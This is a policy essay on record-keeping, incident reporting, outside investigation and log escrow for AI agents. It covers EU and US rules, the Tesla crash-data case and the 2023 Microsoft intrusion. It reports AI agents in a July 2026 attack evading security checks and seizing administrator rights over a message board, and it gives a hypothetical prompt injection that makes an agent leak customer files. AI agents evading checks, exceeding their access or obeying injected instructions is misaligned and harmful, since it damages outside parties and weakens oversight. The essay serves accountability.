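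The July attack clearly doesn't fit the first three. It might fit the last, since The Next Web reports that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies. OpenAI could argue that evading another company's checks is not deceiving the developer, or that the evasion did not show a higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 does cover internal models, but its threshold is so high that an attack by about 700 agents may not count.

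SB 53 also requires the largest developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must regularly send the state summaries of how they assess the risks from using their models internally. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full text for five years. But the law sets no minimum period for keeping transcripts or other logs, so a company could report an incident on time and then delete most of the evidence.

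New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. California usually allows 15 days, so a company that operates in both states will probably prepare one report to meet New York's deadline. Investigators may learn very little in the first 72 hours. When OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July 2026, two days after it began stopping its test runs, it could not have known how many agents had taken part.

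Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. Because these audits don't need an incident to trigger them, they could reveal poor records at a company that hasn't had one. Their effectiveness depends largely on what the auditor is allowed to see.

The White House accord of September 2026 also includes a promise of outside review. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke the promise might get bad press but would not be breaking the law.

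State officials can also order companies to preserve or hand over records under general powers that don't depend on AI laws. The Next Web reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents after the July attack, and that Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. Such orders can't recover records that were never made or had already been deleted.

### The duties side by side

The table includes the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, because many AI incidents will involve personal data.

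| Rule | Duty | Trigger | Deadline or period | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 11 and 18 | Write and keep technical documentation | Putting a high-risk system on the market | Write before sale, keep for 10 years | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Log events and keep the logs | Use of a high-risk system | Keep for at least 6 months | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
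| AI Act, Article 73 | Report to national authorities or the AI Office | A serious incident with a likely causal link | 2, 10 or 15 days | In force, but probably nothing to apply to |
| Code of Practice | Report to the AI Office and keep the file | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, keep for 5 years | Applies to signatories |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Report to the data protection authority | A leak or loss of personal data that puts people at risk | 72 hours | In force |
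| California, SB 53 | Report to the Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if life is in danger | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Report to the state | A safety incident | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Undergo an audit | A new year | Annual | Starts 2028 |
| White House accord | Work with an outside auditor or evaluator | The company's own promise | No legal deadline | Voluntary |

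### A leak at a furniture shop

Suppose a furniture retailer in Lyon uses an agent to decide which customers may pay in instalments. A software company in Dublin built the agent on an American developer's model and first sold it in January 2028. The agent judges creditworthiness, so it is high-risk. One applicant uploads a bank statement containing a hidden instruction, and the agent emails the files of 3,000 customers to an outside address. The retailer discovers this at 10:00 on Monday 4 September 2028.

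| Who reports | What | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer | The incident and the agent's part in it | The software company first, then the French market surveillance authority | Immediately |
| The retailer | The leak of personal data | The French data protection authority | 10:00 on Thursday 7 September |
| The retailer | What leaked and how customers can protect themselves | The 3,000 customers | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
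| The software company | A serious incident | The French market surveillance authority | Tuesday 19 September |
| The model's developer | A serious incident involving its model | The AI Office | 5 or 15 days after it learns of its model's involvement |

The retailer has the most urgent tasks but knows the least about how the agent works. The privacy report and the AI report are separate duties, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 serious incident reporting deployer guide* also notes. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, the Commission's draft guidance would pass the software company's reporting duties to the retailer if the company does not answer within 24 hours. The retailer would then have to explain a causal link inside a product it did not build.

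The software company has to decide whether the leak is a serious incident. Nobody died and no infrastructure failed, so the leak counts only if it breaches EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and GDPR requires companies to keep personal data secure. A leak of 3,000 bank statements through a known type of attack therefore probably counts, but a leak of one customer's address might not.

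The deadline could also be two days instead of 15. If the leak breached the law and the files belonged to customers in Belgium and Spain as well as France, it might be a widespread infringement, and the report would be due on Wednesday 6 September. The company would not know its deadline until it found out where the customers live, so its safest course would be to send a short, incomplete report on the first day.

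The model's developer is the least certain to report. It may never hear of the leak unless the software company tells it, and it could argue that the agent's scaffolding was at fault. If the developer itself had sold the agent, the report under Article 73 would go to the AI Office, which could also order the developer to keep all the data and documents needed to check compliance. The AI Office's power would not extend to the retailer, because the amending law leaves independent deployers to national authorities.

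In the United States, the leak would not count under SB 53 because it caused no death or injury and was not close to a catastrophe.

#### Three changes to the story

If the same leak happened in December 2026, the retailer would still have 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. But no one would have a clear duty to report it under Article 73 of the AI Act. The Act would not yet require anyone to keep the agent's logs either, so the investigation would depend on what the software company had chosen to record.

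If the agent had gone on sale in November 2027 and its design had not changed significantly since, most of the Act's duties would not apply to it even in September 2028. So if two retailers suffered identical leaks on the same day, only the one with the newer agent would be sure of having a log.

If the leak came from the retailer's returns agent, the AI Act would probably not require a log or a report, because handling refunds is not on the high-risk list. Yet both agents might have access to the same customer files. The list classifies systems by the decisions they make about people. This is a reasonable way to protect applicants from unfair refusals, but it is a poor way to identify which agents could do damage if hijacked.

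### What the rules leave open

#### How detailed a log has to be

Article 12 requires "a level of traceability" that suits the system's purpose, but readers disagree about what that means. A provider could read it narrowly and log only the time and result of each credit decision, plus any errors. This log would show that the agent assessed the applicant at 09:52, but not the hidden instruction in the bank statement or the email the agent then sent.

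The appliedAI Institute reads the article much more broadly. Besides a log of each use, it recommends records that connect a system's behaviour to its training data, and a run identifier that lets an engineer reconstruct how the provider made the model. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI systems work together, even logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough, because many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible for what or from a person who failed to exercise oversight. On this view, a log for the retailer would also have to show whether anyone was supposed to review the agent's emails, and whether they did.

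The broad reading fits the article's purpose better, since nobody can identify a risk from a log that omits its cause. But a provider facing a fine would point to the text, which lists specific fields only for biometric systems. The standards will probably settle most of this in practice.

#### Whose logs, and for how long

Six months of logs may not be enough to investigate a slow leak. If the retailer's agent had sent out a few files a day since February, the retailer could lawfully have deleted the first weeks of logs by September. It might then know that customer data had leaked but not which customers were affected. But GDPR prohibits companies from keeping personal data, including in logs, for longer than they need it, and the AI Act leaves that rule in place.

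The duty to keep logs covers only those under a company's control, which leaves another gap. The American developer may hold the best independent copy of what the model received, but Article 19 does not apply to it because it is not the provider of the high-risk system. The amended Article 25 helps a little by requiring the software company and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the software company needs to comply with the Act. Breaking this rule can now lead to a fine. The agreement could cover log retention, but the Act doesn't require this. Flux Point Studios adds that a system often outlives the contract with the company that hosts its logs, so the contract should also specify who receives the logs when it ends.

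#### Whether a log has to be tamper-evident

Article 12 does not mention hashes, signatures or outside copies. A provider could meet the article's wording with a log in an ordinary file that its own administrators can edit. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. A regulator might extend this to the log, but that would protect the log only from outsiders, and the software company in Dublin also has a motive to remove an embarrassing entry.

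A fine for misleading the authorities may discourage such edits if someone can detect them. Until a standard or regulator requires more, a deployer that wants a tamper-evident log will have to require one in the contract, for example by having the software company send the log's latest hash to the retailer's insurer every day.

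## Who should hold the records, and who may read them?

In the furniture retailer example, most of the evidence about the leak would be on the software company's servers in Dublin, and the software company may be at fault. The party under investigation usually holds the records, so it decides where to look for them and how hard to look. Outsiders can ask for a log, but they often can't tell whether it exists. Giving everyone a copy would expose other people's bank statements, which are in the same log.

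### The missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked car, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

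Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", data on what its cameras and software had detected. Once Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, report testimony that this was standard practice. Tesla then held the only copy that anyone could easily read.

According to trial testimony reported in Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), a Tesla lawyer told David Riso, the police investigator, that he didn't need a subpoena to get the data and dictated what to put in a letter instead. In June 2019 Riso took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla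 withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it.

The victims' side began asking Tesla for the data in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers using one identifier for the car's computer and another for the trip. It found camera footage and some logs but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one.

In August 2024 the plaintiffs found another source when they obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker advising the plaintiffs objected because starting it could overwrite the data. He worked from an exact copy of its memory instead, and within minutes found the snapshot and the confirmation from Tesla's servers. "We didn’t think we had it, and we found out we did," Tesla's lawyer later told the jury.

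#### Sanctions, verdict and appeal

The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to decide the case in their favour, or at least to treat the car's defect as established. Federal courts can do either when a party disobeys an order to produce evidence, but they usually require bad faith, harm to the other side's case, and a reason a milder penalty wouldn't work.

In the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), Bloom found Tesla negligent but saw insufficient evidence that it had withheld the data on purpose. The plaintiffs had the snapshot three months before the trial, and she ordered Tesla to pay their costs of recovering and analysing it. Electrek's claim of a deliberate cover-up therefore goes further than the court's findings. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably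 deleted the copy in its central database, which has not been explained.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Both sides had used the snapshot, which showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs argued that the car had failed to warn the driver.

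The missing data may have influenced the award. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions the suggested deletion in discussing the punitive damages. In its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025), Tesla argued that the court should not have let the jury hear about the data dispute. In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reports that on 9 November Tesla was still urging the appeal court to throw it out.

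The plaintiffs were lucky that a second copy survived in a police store. The hacker says he couldn't extract the data from a newer Tesla. An expert named Koopman advises anyone in a serious Tesla crash to make sure nobody touches the car's computer (*Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case*, Insurance Journal, 2025). Someone harmed by an AI agent usually has nothing comparable to secure, because the agent ran on someone else's servers.

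### The log that cost extra

A company can also lack evidence because it bought the cheaper version of a product. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read US government email. The State Department noticed the intrusion in mid-June because its staff had written an alert, called "Big Yellow Taxi", that checked a log of which mailbox items someone had opened.

Log entries from the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online intrusion showed an unexpected application, according to CISA and the FBI's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023). ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* notes that this log was available only with Microsoft's premium audit product. A customer on the standard plan could have had the same intruder in its mailboxes and no such entries to check.

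The plan also determined how far back a customer could look. Microsoft advised customers to search their logs from April 2021 to June 2023. An analyst quoted by Directions on Microsoft (2023) said that customers on one common plan could no longer see logs from before June 2023, and those on the more expensive plan could go back only to September 2022. Only customers who had set up the right logging before April 2021 could cover the whole period.

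In July 2023 Microsoft promised standard customers more types of logs and 180 days of storage instead of 90, at no extra cost. The longer storage came first, and a security architect quoted in Redmondmag's *Microsoft Purview Audit Standard Perks May Not Arrive Until 2024* (2023) said the mail-access entries wouldn't follow until September 2024. In the meantime, CISA announced that federal agencies would get the expanded logs regardless of their plan. CISA also wants all technology providers to supply good audit logs without charging extra or making customers switch them on.

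The same principle would suit AI agents. A provider already processes every prompt and tool result, so it can record them for much less than a customer would spend building a separate recorder. Storage costs money, and a provider could reasonably charge for keeping logs for years. But customers who can't see what an agent did in their own accounts last week can't investigate even an obvious incident.

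### When a court can presume a defect

The law can make withholding evidence more expensive. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they were careful.

Under Article 9, once claimants have presented enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and take trade secrets into account. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which would help when the evidence is a very long raw log.

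If the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product is defective. The claimant doesn't have to prove bad faith, but still has to prove the damage and that the defect caused it. If the damage is typical of that kind of defect, the court must presume the causal link too. The defendant can try to rebut either presumption.

US federal courts are more forgiving when a party has lost electronic records. They can tell a jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to that party only if it meant to deprive its opponent of them. Deliberate or reckless behaviour can still bring severe penalties. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) describes a trade-secrets case in which a startup failed to preserve electronic records and the court imposed the severest penalty, ending the case by ruling against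 the startup.

Article 10 has two other presumptions that could help people harmed by AI. A court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them, for instance because the product is so complex. It must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. The directive's recitals give the example of a product that lacks the logging the law requires. Once the AI Act's logging rules apply, a company that sells a high-risk system without a log could therefore find it harder to defend itself in court.

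#### How much would this have changed?

If a court had applied these rules to the Tesla crash, the plaintiffs would not have needed to show that Tesla hid the snapshot deliberately, so its negligence might have been enough for the presumption. But they would still have had to show that Tesla had the snapshot, and until October 2024 nobody outside the company could do that. The rules make the consequences of getting caught worse, but they don't make a hidden record easier to find.

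The directive also covers only some kinds of harm. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but companies can't claim for their own losses. If an agent deleted a family's photo archive, the family could sue under the directive, but the retailer that refunded €405 too much could not. The 3,000 customers in Lyon couldn't sue under it either if the leak of their bank statements was their only harm, because the directive does not cover an invasion of privacy by itself. They would have to rely on GDPR.

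A company that keeps its logs only for the legal minimum of six months may also have nothing left to disclose by the time a claimant sues. Claimants have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and their right to sue usually expires ten years after the product went on sale.

### What METR and Redwood agreed to

A lawsuit is a slow way to get records, and the victim has to know whom to sue. OpenAI let the investigators from METR and Redwood see its transcripts less than three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The investigators had no legal right to see them, so they depended on terms that OpenAI would accept.

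#### Scope

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation could cover. Six of the seven questions resembled ones METR had proposed in an earlier post on how outsiders should investigate such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question is fair, but its answer could shift some of the blame away from the model.

METR's post had proposed three topics that the agreement left out: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour. These matter more than the exact order of events for preventing the next incident.

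#### Access

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. Wijk and colleagues noticed no sign of redaction, but could not compare the transcripts with the originals.

The investigators also couldn't fully check the message board. By 19 July agents had administrator rights over the computers that ran it, and OpenAI didn't make its copy until the next day. An agent could have edited old messages before then. The investigators think this is unlikely, but they had no transcripts from those last days.

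#### Publication and money

The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private version of the report had more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used.

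The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. This safeguard takes little effort and is useful because readers who can't see the redacted material still know that the investigators have seen it and whether they think it matters.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted the free credits for analysing the transcripts. It also needed future access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their editing and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have had less reason to worry about this.

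### What accident investigators can demand

In aviation, the international rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention require the country where an accident happens to investigate it, and they give the investigator in charge unhampered access to the wreckage and the flight recorders. The purpose of the investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) conducts these investigations.

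| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB after an airline accident |
|---|---|---|
| Why can they investigate? | OpenAI invited them | The law requires an investigation |
| Who sets the scope? | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed the questions | The NTSB |
| How do they get records? | They ask | They can inspect and test evidence and issue subpoenas |
| Who controls publication? | OpenAI could redact non-public information | The NTSB, within legal limits on cockpit recordings and trade secrets |
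| Who pays? | METR, apart from OpenAI's free credits | Mainly taxpayers |

The NTSB relies on manufacturers and airlines in its investigations because their engineers know the aircraft, but it sets the rules for their participation. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information from one investigation after Boeing discussed the case with journalists. At OpenAI, by contrast, the company controlled access to the information.

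That investigation also shows the limits of legal powers, since a subpoena can't recover missing or overwritten records. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel and put it back without four bolts. Boeing could find no record of the removal, and its security footage had already been overwritten. The cockpit voice recording was also lost, because the recorder kept only two hours and nobody stopped it in time.

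The law also protects people who cooperate. A US court can't use the NTSB's report on probable cause as evidence in a claim for damages, and the NTSB can't publish cockpit audio. These limits make it easier for witnesses to be frank, and victims' lawyers can still use the underlying facts.

#### Would this work for AI?

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board on this model in 2016. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who can investigate incidents involving self-driving cars, with powers to obtain evidence and a duty to identify safety lessons rather than assign blame. No comparable body covers AI agents. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work under agreements with the companies, as METR and Redwood did.

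The United States had a partial model for cyberattacks in the Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined the Microsoft case in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). But the board could not compel evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

An AI board would need incident reports to know where to investigate, because serious incidents can go unnoticed, as several of the 2026 break-ins did for months. The NTSB mostly doesn't have this problem, since everyone knows when an airliner has crashed. The AI board also couldn't send a team to every minor failure, such as a faulty refund. It might be sensible to start by giving it powers over the few incidents that seriously harm outsiders, including those caused by models that were never for sale.

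### Private conversations

Making records easier for investigators to access increases the risk to the people whose words are in them. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had reproduced. The order exempted some business customers but affected many people who had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended that September.

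In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant chats. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

OpenAI's proposal would have protected more people, but the defendant would again have decided what counted as evidence. A neutral expert could instead run the search under terms that both sides can see and release only the matches. This works when the parties know what they are looking for, but an investigator who doesn't yet know the cause of an incident may need to read more widely.

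Redaction helps, but people can still be identified from what remains. In 2006 AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users with their names replaced by numbers. Within days, reporters identified one woman from her searches. A long conversation with a chatbot can reveal much more, even without a name. Removing more detail protects people better but can also remove evidence, such as a password that an agent stole.

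### Leaked logs

A log of everything an agent reads is also an attractive target for attackers. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a security company, found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. Wiz found it within minutes of starting to look, so others may have found it first. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it.

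To stop an intruder who opened the database from reading the entries, the company would have had to encrypt each one before storing it and keep the key on a different system. Encrypting the disk would not have helped, because a database decrypts its contents for anyone with access.

Encryption can also reconcile deletion with a tamper-evident log. If the company encrypts each customer's entries with a key unique to that customer, it can destroy the key when the customer asks for deletion. The text becomes unreadable, but the encrypted entries remain and the hash chain still works. But a company that controls the keys can destroy evidence the same way, much faster than by deleting a year of logs.

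### Watching the workers

The transcript in the payroll example cleared the employee of sending the file. It would also show her manager every question she had asked the office agent that day, perhaps including one about sick leave or a job elsewhere. If staff expect managers to read their prompts, they may move to private chatbots that the company doesn't log.

France's data protection authority dealt with a similar problem when it fined Amazon's French warehouse business in December 2023. It objected, among other things, that Amazon kept detailed data from each worker's scanner for 31 days, longer than it needed to manage the work.

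An employer can reduce the harm by separating security records from performance management. Investigators could open an employee's transcripts only for a named incident and with approval from someone outside her line of management, and the system could log each access. In a company with a works council or union, a representative could check that log. But the employer still owns the system and can change the rules, so a written agreement protects employees better than a software setting.

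### What it costs to keep everything

Storing text is fairly cheap. If a company's agents carry out a million runs a day and each transcript takes up 0.4 megabytes, six months of transcripts would fill about 72 terabytes. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, a fairly typical cloud price, keeping them would cost about $1,440 a month. Screenshots and copies of whole machines would cost far more.

Reading the transcripts is much more expensive. The outside investigators used about $400,000 of credits on roughly 1,300 transcripts, or around $300 each. Those transcripts were unusually long and the investigators searched them many times. But even at one cent each, reading every transcript in the example once would cost $10,000 a day.

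Tiered retention reduces cost and privacy risk. A company might keep full transcripts for three months, then only the tool calls, approvals and hashes for two years, and hold anything connected with a suspected incident until the investigation ends. But the company has to recognise an incident before the full transcript expires, and Anthropic took at least six months to find its January incident. For agents that can reach the internet or spend money, keeping full transcripts for at least a year seems better.

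### Giving a copy to someone else

In escrow, a neutral third party holds something and releases it only under agreed conditions. Putting logs in escrow addresses the custody problem. The software company in Dublin could encrypt its AI agent's log every night and send a copy to an escrow provider. If a customer sued, the company could no longer claim that it couldn't find the log.

The escrow agent shouldn't be able to read the log alone, or it would become another place for a leak. The software company can prevent this by splitting the key. Suppose the key is the number 7. The company picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

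*y* = 7 + 3*x*

It gives the escrow agent the point (1, 10), the retailer's insurer (2, 13) and a court-approved expert (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One of them alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Adi Shamir published this idea in 1979. Real systems use it with much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that hides the key completely.

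The software company has to destroy its own copy of the key only if it should not be able to read the escrowed log. It would usually keep its copy, since its engineers need the records to fix faults, but it could no longer delete the log held outside the company.

| Who | What they could normally read | When they could read more |
|---|---|---|
| The software company's engineers | Recent logs for the systems they maintain | During an incident, with each access recorded |
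| The retailer | Everything the agent did in its own account | If its contract or a court allows |
| A customer | Their own conversations and the decisions about them | Through a court, if they have a plausible claim |
| An accident investigator | Incident reports | After a serious incident, under legal powers |
| The escrow agent | Nothing | Never alone |

Escrow doesn't make a log complete, so someone still has to compare the log with a separate record. Any two of the three key holders could collude to open the log, and if two lost their parts of the key, no one could open it. A court order can reach the escrowed logs as easily as it reached ChatGPT's, so the escrow agent should delete its copies on a fixed schedule unless there is a reason to keep them.

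The retailer would do best to ask for escrow before signing the contract, because the software company would have little reason to agree after a leak.
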